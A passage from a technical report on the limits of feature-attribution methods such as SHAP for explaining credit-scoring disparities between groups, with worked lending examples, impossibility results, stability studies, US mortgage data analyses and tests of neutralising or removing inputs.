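An attribution can also identify drivers of a disparity that does not exist. Suppose a lender wants to measure overspending, s, but can't observe it directly. It has data on card spending, x1 = s + n, where n is the local cost of living, and a cost-of-living index, x2 = n. The model predicts default from x1 − x2, which equals s. Average overspending is the same in both groups, but average n is 3 points higher in the protected group because it lives in more expensive cities.

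The score gap is zero, but independent filling-in attributes +3 to card spending and −3 to the index. Conditional filling-in makes these shares smaller but not zero. They are +0.75 and −0.75 if s and n are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A lender who saw a location-based input listed as a driver and neutralised it would create a 3-point gap.

Statisticians call an input like the index a suppressor. By itself it contains no information about the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from an input that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to subtract its effect on blood pressure. The paper lists methods that assign importance to suppressors, including Shapley values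 under both filling-in rules, LIME, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations. Simple models have the same problem. The best linear model for the lending example has weights of 1 and −1, so the index gets as large a weight as the informative input.

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to meet a minimum condition they call the statistical association property, which is that a method should assign importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome. Without this condition, they say, even a large attribution to a protected characteristic is ambiguous, because the model may be exploiting the characteristic or removing its influence from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues for the same condition.

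The +3 and −3 still describe the formula correctly, since raising the index by 3 points does lower the score by 3. But they are not evidence that the index is informative about default or that it harms the protected group. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance separately from association and from usefulness in prediction. An input is causally relevant only if setting it to different values would change the outcome, and editing the cost index in someone's file would not change whether that person repays. An analyst can avoid part of the confusion by reporting the total gap first, then the positive and negative shares together. Ranking inputs by absolute size would put both at the top and hide that they cancel.

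One repair, called Pattern, measures how the model's output varies with each input on its own. In the lending example, the score does not vary with the cost index, so Pattern correctly assigns the index no importance. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions for non-linear models have improved results on benchmarks with known answers. But in the example with two utilisation records, the score varies just as much with the record the model does not use as with the one it does, so Pattern would assign importance to both. A lender needs another method to establish which inputs the formula uses.

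### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution about the effect of changing an input. An invented example with one input shows the idea. An applicant has 60% utilisation, the reference record has 10%, and two models give these predictions:

| Utilisation | Model A, predicted default | Model B, predicted default |
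|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 25% |
| 55% | 19% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |

Utilisation has an attribution of 10 points in both models, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. But if the applicant reduced utilisation to 55%, predicted default would fall by 1 point under model A and rise by 2.5 points under model B. The attribution compares only the applicant and the reference, so it doesn't show how the prediction changes between them.

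The theorem covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a related method for neural networks.

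The proof assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, the family contains a model for every combination of attribution value and local behaviour.

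The result applies when an analyst uses attributions to decide whether a model has some local behaviour, for example that raising utilisation raises predicted default. If the analyst's rule detects the behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, then the rule must raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some model that doesn't, so its worst-case guarantee is no better than that of random guessing.

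This result describes the worst case and does not apply to every credit model. Attributions correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model, so they are reliable for a logistic regression when the analyst works in log-odds. Model B is impossible if the lender constrains the model so that predicted default never falls as utilisation rises. Boosted trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so they don't strictly meet the assumptions, but with small enough steps they can imitate either model in the table.

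Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem occurs outside contrived worst cases. They considered a family of one-input curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, which is too simple for their main theorem to apply. At the point they studied, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time.

Despite the theorem, attributions can still account for a score gap. Suppose everyone in the protected group has 60% utilisation and everyone in the comparison group has 10%. Utilisation accounts for the whole 10-point gap under both models, and giving everyone the same utilisation would remove it under both. But the attribution can't show the effect of a smaller change. A debt-advice programme that cut the protected group's utilisation to 55% would narrow the gap to 9 points under model A and widen it to 12.5 under model B.

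A lender with access to its own model can answer such questions by changing the input and rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs for sensitivity to a 5% change, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. A lender that scores applicants in bulk can easily do that many runs.

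### Disputes over exact Shapley values

Computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can mislead even when the tool calculates them exactly. They use a logical definition of relevance, in which an input is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. A set is minimal if, after removing any one fact, the rest would no longer guarantee the decision.

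Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a past bankruptcy or utilisation above 90%. For an applicant with a bankruptcy and low utilisation, the bankruptcy alone guarantees refusal, so utilisation is irrelevant by this standard. If all four combinations of the two facts are equally common in the reference data, the Shapley values for refusal are +3/8 for the bankruptcy and −1/8 for the low utilisation. The −1/8 correctly describes the average effect of low utilisation, which lowers the chance of refusal when bankruptcy status is unknown. It is wrong as an explanation of this refusal, because utilisation had no bearing on it.

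The opposite error is also possible, because two effects can cancel, as they did for late payments in the ten-applicant approval table. In another invented model, having a mortgage lowers predicted default for people with newer credit files and raises it for people with older ones:

| | No mortgage | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| File under ten years old | 8% | 2% |
| File over ten years old | 3% | 5% |

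In this example, an applicant has a mortgage and an older credit file, and the four combinations of mortgage status and file age are again equally common in the reference data. Adding the mortgage first lowers the expected prediction from 4.5% to 3.5%, and adding it after the file's age raises the expected prediction from 4% to 5%. These changes average to zero, so the mortgage's attribution is zero, although the same applicant without a mortgage would have a predicted default risk of 3% instead of 5%.

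*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) identifies cases where Shapley values give zero to a relevant input, give a non-zero value to an irrelevant one, or rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that for every even number of inputs from four upwards, some function has an explanation that gives zero to a relevant input and a non-zero value to an irrelevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models that output a number, as credit models do. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often a model trained on credit data is one of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*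 leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

The critics have since proposed keeping the Shapley rule but changing the quantity it divides. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, redefine SHAP scores to remove the known flaws and support the new definition with preliminary experiments. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from research on database queries, describes the fault as a missing axiom, namely that an input belonging to no minimal set should get zero. It suggests measures that are built from the minimal sets and satisfy this axiom. In the bankruptcy example, these measures would give utilisation a score of zero.

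Measures of this kind are better suited to explaining one applicant's refusal than a disparity between groups. They reflect which facts guarantee a decision, so they don't add up to predicted default, and the differences between their group averages don't add up to the score gap. A lender that wanted to divide the gap among the inputs would have to give up the logical standard or find another way to meet it.

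### Experiments with a known answer

Proofs show what can go wrong, and experiments can give some idea of how often it does. In a planted-bias experiment, the researcher builds a fault into the data, then counts how often the method flags the faulty input and how often it flags a sound one. SHAP's simulated loans, described earlier, are a small example. Attributing errors in women's default records to the shopping score counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But the simulations included only a few faults, so they can't give a general detection rate.

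Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the planted causes, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that drops most of its inputs, and ranked the genes by average attribution. Both filling-in rules found more of the true causes than random ordering would, and conditional filling-in found more than independent filling-in at each position in the ranking.

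The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Independent filling-in gives the dropped genes no credit, even if one of them is the true cause, while conditional filling-in spreads credit across the group. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated inputs, and found that the model itself spread the credit. Credit files with several hundred overlapping inputs present the same difficulty. If a faulty input has a close substitute and the model uses the substitute instead, an independent attribution will miss the faulty input.

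Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on five standard tabular datasets, one of them about credit approvals. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network, using the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They checked these judgments by rerunning each model with one input moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range, rather than by planting a bias. They then compared detection rates with false-alarm rates at 40 thresholds, ranging from lenient to strict.

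SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the applicant, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular tasks and no better than guessing on others. These results support the theorem and are a good reason not to use SHAP to advise applicants on what to change. They don't measure how often SHAP misidentifies the source of a group disparity, because every test was about small changes to a single case.

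In all these experiments, the people who built the models had no stake in the outcome. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that a model's owner can deliberately make attributions hide discrimination.

### Why scores for faithfulness disagree

When the right answer is unknown, researchers often grade an attribution for faithfulness, also called fidelity, which means how accurately it describes what the model does. Many grading methods exist, and they can rank the same attributions in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 for the case they explain. They compare three attributions using three common criteria:

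| Attributions for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Error in predicting the effect of removing each input (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

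Each attribution is best by one criterion. The calculations are correct, and the model is not especially strange, since adding an input never lowers its score. Removing only input 1 lowers the score by 12 points, more than removing any other single input. But inputs 1 and 2 without the others produce a score of only 1, so they are a poor choice if the goal is to find the two inputs that best support the score on their own.

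Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement for attributions. An attribution can be a prediction of what happens when one input changes, a ranking of the inputs, or a selection of the ones that matter most. Analysts have to decide which of these they want before they evaluate an attribution, and Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use should determine that choice.

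Their example from lending is a refused applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each input, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed item. Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone can also miss inputs that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is present, and the applicant has both, removing one changes nothing, so the ranking gives both an effect of zero.

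The same conflict can arise with a disparity. Suppose everyone in the protected group has all four problems and everyone in the comparison group has none. The gap is 9.5 in log-odds, and the Shapley shares, with the comparison group as reference data, are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for credit history and utilisation. Delinquency has the largest share, but giving everyone the comparison group's utilisation would cut the gap by 4, compared with 3 for delinquency.

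Methods for grading attributions can also repeat the attributions' errors. A popular test removes the inputs with the largest attributions and checks whether the model becomes less accurate. Haufe and colleagues point out that removing a suppressor always makes the model less accurate, so an attribution that gives a suppressor a large share passes. In the card-spending example, this test would count the cost-of-living index as an important input, although it has no association with default and the two groups have the same average score.

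## How results change with the run, the model and the loan segment

A tool's answer can change when an analyst reruns the tool, retrains the model, regroups an input's categories or looks at one part of the loan book. The faults described so far would remain even if the answer were the same every time.

Not all of these changes matter. Suppose one run attributes 3.1 points of a score gap to utilisation and 3.0 to late payments, and the next run attributes 2.9 and 3.1. The top-ranked input is different, but a reviewer would conclude both times that each input widens the gap by about 3 points. If the figure for late payments fell to 0.2 or −1.5, the reviewer would have to explain the gap differently. Most stability studies count changes in the ranked lists for individual applicants, so they count harmless swaps together with serious changes.

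### Random sampling and reference data

The earlier model with an 8-point gap shows roughly how much attributions can change when a tool draws a new sample of reference records. Utilisation has a weight of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 30 points, so the average utilisation of 100 randomly chosen records typically differs from the true average by about 3 points (30 divided by the square root of 100). This moves every applicant's attribution for utilisation by about 0.6 points of predicted default. The same calculation gives 0.4 points for delinquencies and 0.3 for credit history. Two inputs with attributions within half a point of each other can easily swap ranks.

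Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary between runs on real loan data. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test applicant five times, drawing 100 new reference records each time. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset from which they used 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs, the top input for a neural network's predictions differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Explanations for the same type of network were much steadier on German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants, where an applicant's usual top input stayed first in about 96% of runs.

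Between runs, the sizes of the attributions changed much less than their order did. Hwang and colleagues compared each pair of runs with benchmarks for random variation, and almost no pair exceeded the benchmark for the overall size of the change. But for the network on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs changed by more than their benchmark in 49% of pairs. Such changes occur when several attributions are nearly equal, and they can occur even when the model is very confident about the applicant.

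Part of this error disappears when the analyst compares groups, because an input's share of a gap depends on the reference data only if inputs interact. If inputs do interact, explaining more applicants won't remove the error, because every explanation uses the same reference sample. Hwang and colleagues did not repeat a group comparison, so the 42.9% is not an estimate of how often the main driver of a disparity would change.

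Using more reference records reduces the error but takes longer. Even with 100 records, explaining the 9,000 test borrowers once for a single model and setting took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A common shortcut is to group the reference data into clusters and use one summary record for each. This makes the results much more repeatable, but it also changes the reference data and therefore the results. An analyst who checked only repeatability would choose the clusters and miss this change. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs differed from those obtained with the full reference data by more than the benchmark in 89% of comparisons with clusters, against 6% with random samples.

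### Retraining and changing the model

Retraining can also change which of several similar inputs a model relies on. Hwang and colleagues tested the effects of retraining and of new reference records separately. Retraining generally changed the ranked lists more on German Credit, while new reference records generally changed them more on the larger Give Me Some Credit. A lender with few past loans therefore has more reason to retrain its model several times before naming an input as a driver of bias, because rerunning the explanation tool on one fitted model would miss most of the variation.

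Changing the type of model can change the conclusion as well as the ranking of inputs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compares two models on a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loans. In a logistic regression, the interest rate and a previous default on the applicant's credit file had two of the largest positive weights. In a more accurate model that combined boosted trees with a neural network, the same two inputs ranked twelfth and sixteenth out of 17 by average attribution, while the loan grade, a rating assigned by the lender, ranked second. Pratama and Tseng argue that the grade already reflects the interest rate and the credit file, so neither adds much to the second model. Someone who read only that model's attributions might conclude that past defaults hardly matter, although they probably affect the score through the grade.

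### Small errors in an applicant's data

Reported incomes contain rounding errors, and credit files are often a few weeks out of date. An explanation that changes completely because of such small errors in the inputs is hard to defend.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose an index of how stable attributions are when inputs change slightly. They add random noise of about 3% to an applicant's numerical inputs, recalculate the attributions and measure how much they change, giving the most weight to the top-ranked inputs. The index is 1 if the attributions don't change and 0 if the average change is at least as large as the attributions. They used a version of SHAP that calculates exact values for tree models, so random sampling of input sets did not add to the changes. For 100 German Credit applicants with 20 noisy copies each, the average index was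 0.97 for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and between 0.89 and 0.97 for three kinds of boosted trees.

The noise affected only seven of the 20 inputs, because the other 13 were categories, so these scores are less reassuring than they look. The order of the inputs can also change while the index stays high. With two inputs, the index gives two-thirds of the weight to the first. If attributions of 2.00 and 1.95 become 1.94 and 2.00, the top input changes but the index is still 0.97.

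Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, got much worse results for SHAP on applications for home-equity credit lines. They shifted the data of each of 500 applicants slightly towards that of a typical similar applicant, discarded any change that altered the predicted class, and compared the order of the attributions before and after the change. On a scale where 100% means an identical order, SHAP averaged 9% and LIME 23% for a neural network. DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through a network's layers, averaged 84%.

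The two studies used different data and models, and measured different things. Vascotto and colleagues used a rank correlation, which falls as much when two negligible inputs swap places as when the top two do. Sampling error may also have lowered the scores of SHAP and LIME, but not that of DeepLIFT, which does not sample. A score of 9% is a good reason not to rely on the full ranked list for one applicant, but it doesn't show that the main drivers changed. A high score wouldn't show that a method had found the right drivers either, since a method that gave every applicant the same list would score 100%.

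### Rare defaults

Most loans are repaid, so a model can look accurate while detecting few defaults. Developers often rebalance the training data by dropping repaid loans, duplicating defaults or creating artificial ones. SMOTE, a popular technique, creates artificial defaults with values between those of real ones.

Văduva and colleagues calculated their index with and without SMOTE. On German Credit, where 30% of applicants are bad risks, the differences were small. The index fell from 0.93 to 0.91 for one kind of boosted trees and rose from 0.89 to 0.91 for another. On data about employees, 16% of whom had left their jobs, it fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for the first kind of boosted trees and from 0.94 to 0.77 for the random forest. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that the rarity of leavers caused the larger drop. But many loan books have default rates well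 below 16%, so German Credit is a poor guide to how rebalancing would affect them.

### How the data record an input

Analysts routinely group ages into bands and merge small categories. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how such changes affect attributions in models that predict income and public health insurance from US census records. In one example, they kept the model and the SHAP tool fixed but replaced a person's exact age with the median of one of 12 age bands. Age fell from first to fifth in that person's SHAP ranking. Across their tests, age moved by as many as 20 places, and when it started at the top, it often fell by three to five.

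The attribution for race was just as sensitive, and could fall almost to zero when the analysts put white and Asian people, or white and Black people, in one category. Similarly, a lender that records race only as "white" or "other" could miss a disparity because groups with opposite experiences may cancel out within "other".

When software splits a category into several yes-or-no inputs, the category can look less important than it is. Suppose housing status accounts for 3 points of a score gap and utilisation for 2. If the software splits housing into "rents", "owns" and "has a mortgage", with 1 point each, utilisation ranks first. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by adding up the contributions of the separate race inputs, and an analyst can do the same for any category. Adding up doesn't help if someone merged categories before building the model, because the distinction is no longer in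 the data.

These tests used census data and individual explanations, so the size of the effect on a credit disparity remains unknown.

### Race and loan size in US mortgage data

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires US lenders to report their mortgage applications, including each applicant's race. Several studies have applied Shapley values to the 2017 records for New York State, and they disagree about which models treat Black applicants fairly.

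Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023), in *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, trained models on 157,269 of these records to predict which applications lenders had declined. The inputs were the applicant's race and six others, such as income and loan purpose. The attributions therefore describe how much a model uses race directly, whereas a search for proxies examines a credit model that excludes race. The models also predict lenders' past decisions instead of default. None of the inputs was a credit score, so the attribution to race could partly reflect differences in creditworthiness that the other inputs didn't capture.

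The outcome label is also questionable. The records came from two HMDA categories, loans made and applications "approved but not accepted". Agarwal and colleagues treat the second as declined by the lender, but in HMDA reporting it normally means the lender approved the application and the applicant did not take the loan.

Race accounted for about 33% of the total attribution in the logistic regression and 4% in the random forest. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the random forest was ethically preferable. Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, a 2024 conference paper, then divided the same number of records at the median loan amount and trained separate models for each half. The share of race in each model's attributions was:

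| Model | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

Race appears to have almost no influence on the random forest's predictions in the full data, but it is the dominant influence for larger loans. Giudici and Neelakantan call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears in the combined data. They conclude that both models are biased.

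An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | White applicants | Declined | Black applicants | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 800 | 80 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Large loans | 200 | 8 (4%) | 400 | 28 (7%) |
| All loans | 1,000 | 88 (8.8%) | 1,000 | 88 (8.8%) |

Lenders decline 7% of Black applicants for large loans and 4% of white ones, but the overall decline rates are identical because a larger share of Black applicants want large loans, which lenders decline less often. If a model predicts exactly these rates from race and loan size, the Shapley rule divides the overall gap of zero into +0.9 percentage points for race and −0.9 for loan size. The 0.9 is the 3-point gap for large loans multiplied by 30%, the share of all applicants who want one. So the gap for large loans doesn't appear in the overall rates, the attributions for the whole loan book understate it,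 and only the figures for large loans show its full size.

The reversal is therefore plausible, but the evidence for the 91% is weak. Both studies measure an input's importance by summing its signed attributions over all applicants, so positive and negative values cancel. In a linear model, an input's attributions are positive for applicants on one side of the reference average and negative for those on the other, so they sum to zero over the reference data however important the input is. In practice, the sum over applicants can be mostly sampling error or the result of a difference between the reference data and the applicants. The usual measure of importance avoids this problem by averaging the attributions' absolute values.

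Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real problem. They rebalanced the data in three ways and fitted a logistic regression to each version. The weight of loan purpose hardly changed (0.97, 0.96 and 0.96), but its summed attribution went from 467 to −53,261 to −17,691. The datasets differ in size, which affects how large the sum can get but not its sign. They also used a second measure, based on how much each input contributes to the variation in the predictions. On this measure, race ranked third in all three versions, and its share was about 8% in the logistic regression and 2% in the random forest. Both measures therefore indicate that the logistic regression relies more on race than the random forest does, but they differ on how much more.

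Giudici and Neelakantan didn't report the second measure for the two halves of the data. Their percentages are also shares of each model's own total, so 91% of a small total could be a small effect. They tested whether the input rankings from the two halves were correlated, found no significant correlation and took this as a sign that the halves differ. With six inputs, a correlation has to be close to 0.9 to be significant, so the test would miss most real similarities. A better check would be to fit one model to all the loans and report the race attribution for large and small loans in percentage points, with a range from repeated runs.

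Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, report that Babaei, Giudici and Neelakantan found the same reversal in a 2025 paper, and describe the conflict with Agarwal and colleagues as unresolved. Atif and Giudici's own analysis is closer to a lender's problem because they leave race out of the models and use it only to compare groups. The data cover 446,902 New York applications from 2017, of which lenders declined about 18%. They measure whether prediction errors fall differently on the two racial groups, rather than dividing a gap in approvals, and then retrain each model with one input left out at a time.

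The random forest had the best fairness score of four models on the full data, but the worst after Atif and Giudici dropped white applicants at random until the groups were the same size. They show that the score is sensitive to group sizes with a simulation in which adding random errors to the minority group's predictions made every model look fairer. They recommend reading the score alongside a statistical test that corrects for group sizes, which found a significant difference in all four models.

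Loan purpose was the most influential input in all four models, meaning that removing it improved the fairness score the most. But removing it also raised the statistic behind the corrected test, which is larger when the groups' errors differ more, from 19 to 41 for the random forest and from 79 to 137 for the logistic regression. The two measures therefore give opposite results on whether removing loan purpose narrows or widens the disparity, so a reviewer can't tell whether the input helps or harms the minority group, even though the models agree that it matters most.

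Dividing a loan book into segments doesn't always change the results. Chen, Giudici and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Fairness in Credit Scoring*, studied 119,857 credit ratings of small and medium-sized companies in four European countries. They fitted separate models by country and by industry, and found no significant differences in how the inputs contributed. Countries and industries are not protected groups, though, so we can infer little about race or sex from this result.

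### When a language model writes the explanation

Some developers now have a language model turn attributions into a plain-English explanation. This adds another step where the conclusion can change. Pratama and Tseng built such a system for their consumer loans and checked one of its explanations against the numbers. The applicant earned $92,000 a year, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% chance of default.

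Loan size raised the predicted risk most, with an attribution of +0.33, about three times the next largest. The written explanation omitted it and instead cited the applicant's age, income, housing and business plans as reasons for the high risk. Three of those four claims had the wrong direction, because age, income and business plans had negative attributions, which lowered the predicted risk. The text was fluent and correctly described the applicant as high-risk, so a busy loan officer would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

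Pratama and Tseng say that this single case can't establish how often such errors occur. The language model was also tiny by 2026 standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and a leading model might well have done better. The case does show that careful instructions are not enough to prevent such errors. The prompt supplied the main drivers with their signs, and the explanation was still wrong. Because the system always chose the most likely next word, it would have produced the same wrong explanation every time.

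Pratama and Tseng partly blame the language model's errors on unstable attributions, because income raised the predicted risk about as often as it lowered it across 100 applicants. That split doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are unstable, since even in a simple linear model a below-average income raises predicted risk and an above-average income lowers it. Pratama and Tseng also suggest that the language model followed its own assumptions about credit, such as that high incomes are good and business ventures are risky. That could explain the error about the venture, but not the one about income, where the assumption and the attribution agree.

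Their proposed remedy doesn't depend on the cause. Before anyone sees the text, a program checks that it names only inputs from the supplied list of drivers, gives each a direction that matches the sign of its attribution, and mentions the largest driver. If a check fails, the system uses a fixed template instead. A lender could apply the same checks to a written account of a group disparity, where the equivalent error would be saying that an input widens a gap when it narrows it. The checks only compare the text with the attributions, so they would pass an accurate description of a wrong attribution.

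## What happens to the disparity when the named inputs are changed or removed

A lender can check a named driver by changing or removing that input and measuring the disparity again. The two studies mentioned in the first section made different changes to models with gaps of very different sizes, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Hurlin and colleagues could remove a gender gap by neutralising one input, while Blattner and Spiess found that deleting the named drivers and retraining did little to reduce racial gaps.

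### Fixing one input at each possible value

Hurlin and colleagues' article in *Management Science* (January 2026) introduces a chart called the fairness partial dependence plot. An analyst sets one input to the same value for every applicant, reruns the model and tests whether the groups' approval rates still differ by more than chance would explain. The analyst repeats this for each value the input can take and plots the results. If the original model failed the test but the model passes with the input fixed at one or more of these values, the input is a "candidate variable", their term for a driver.

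The ten applicants from the first example are too few for a statistical test, but they show how the chart works. With everyone's true utilisation, the lender approved 80% of the comparison group and 60% of the protected group. Fixing utilisation gives these results:

| Utilisation set to | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
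| 40% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Three of the four utilisation values close the gap, which would make utilisation a candidate, but 70% does so only because the lender refuses everyone. At 50% the gap is as large as before. An analyst therefore has to report the chosen value and the number of approvals with the test result.

The main application uses the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loans, 310 of them to women. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men defaulted. Hurlin and colleagues trained six kinds of model without gender, and only the neural network failed the test for equal approval rates. They then trained another decision tree, changing only the range of settings they searched, and it failed with a p-value of 0.02. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if approval had nothing to do with gender, and a value below 0.05 is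 a fail.) Six of the tree's 14 inputs were candidates: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, current-account status and whether the applicant had a telephone.

Five of the six inputs were significantly correlated with gender, default or both. The telephone input was much less correlated with either, so an analyst looking for inputs that resemble gender would probably have overlooked it. Hurlin and colleagues explain that holding one input constant can break up a combination of inputs that stands in for gender.

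The small sample is another possible explanation. The p-value implies that the tree's approval rates for men and women differed by about 6 percentage points, and in a sample of this size a gap of about 5 points passes the test. Changing the decisions for three or four women would have been enough to pass. Fixing the telephone input at "none" reduced the gap by more than was needed, to about 2 points, as implied by the new p-value of 0.52. Treating every loan as a business loan reduced the implied gap only to between 4 and 5 points, which also passes.

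### Neutralising and retraining on the same loans

Hurlin and colleagues also retrained the tree without each candidate in turn. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original tree had an AUC of 0.839. For neutralising, the table gives the passing value with the highest AUC.

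| Input | p-value, neutralised | AUC, neutralised | p-value, deleted and retrained | AUC, deleted and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.52 | 0.833 | 0.10 | 0.838 |
| Loan purpose | 0.09 | 0.822 | 0.03 (fail) | 0.780 |
| Savings | 0.52 | 0.821 | 0.03 (fail) | 0.713 |
| Credit history | 0.36 | 0.810 | 0.05 (fail) | 0.834 |
| Account status | 0.07 | 0.742 | 0.99 | 0.673 |
| Loan duration | 0.43 | 0.741 | 0.65 | 0.802 |

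The model passes the fairness test when any of the six inputs is neutralised, but this is true by definition, because an input is a candidate only if fixing it at some value makes the model pass. Deleting an input and retraining the model doesn't guarantee a pass, but it produced one for three of the six. Hurlin and colleagues conclude that neutralising gives the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Their figures support this for loan purpose and savings, but retraining was more accurate for telephone, credit history and loan duration. The model retrained without the telephone input passed the test with almost no loss of accuracy.

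In principle, retraining a model without an input should be at least as accurate on the training data as neutralising that input. A neutralised model is itself a model that ignores the input, and ideal retraining would find the most accurate model of that kind. The retrained tree's large loss of accuracy when savings was deleted therefore reflects the difficulty of fitting a single decision tree, not an unavoidable effect of retraining.

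Neutralising an input also changes how many applicants the lender approves. The original tree approved 828 of the 1,000 applicants, and fixing the telephone input at "none" reduced this to 774. Hurlin and colleagues calculated a weighted error that counts approving a defaulter twice as heavily as refusing a good borrower. Treating every loan as a new-car loan lowered this error by 9%, but it also lowered approvals to 753. When they moved the cutoff to raise approvals to 814, the weighted error was 9% higher than the original tree's.

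Moving the cutoff can also make a model fail a disparity test it had passed. Fixing credit history at one value gave a p-value of 0.52 with 887 approvals, but tightening the cutoff to 840 approvals lowered it to 0.02. Other settings still passed. For example, with every loan treated as a business loan, the tree passed with 830 approvals, and 76.8% of its predictions were correct, compared with 79% originally.

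Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the German models on the same loans, which tends to overstate accuracy. They repeated the exercise on a larger dataset of credit-card clients in Taiwan, with 17,408 for training and 8,575 for testing. Two models failed the fairness test, and the researchers examined one of them, the boosted trees, which had a p-value of 0.02 and an AUC of 0.770. Four of the 13 inputs were candidate sources of the disparity. Fixing one of these, the previous payment, at 3,082 Taiwan dollars for everyone raised the p-value to 0.12 and lowered the AUC only to 0.767.

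Deleting the input and retraining the model also passed for all four Taiwanese candidates. This reduced accuracy more than neutralising did for the previous payment (an AUC of 0.740), about the same for the bill statement, and less for the other two. Fixing credit history produced the problem shown in the last row of the ten-applicant table. The model passed, but only about 27% of its predictions were correct. Since about 78% of clients repaid, it must have been predicting default for nearly everyone.

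They chose the passing values using the same test clients they used to report the results. With dozens of values to try, some will pass partly by luck, so a lender should confirm its choice on applicants not used in the search.

### Deleting the drivers from a credit bureau model

Blattner and Spiess asked companies that sell explanation tools to propose less discriminatory versions of the study's credit bureau models, which included a logistic regression and boosted trees. The companies had already listed the inputs they considered the main drivers of each model's disparity. Many of the lists were informative. When the researchers reweighted applicants so that a listed input had the same distribution in both groups, the AIR rose by 0.17 on average.

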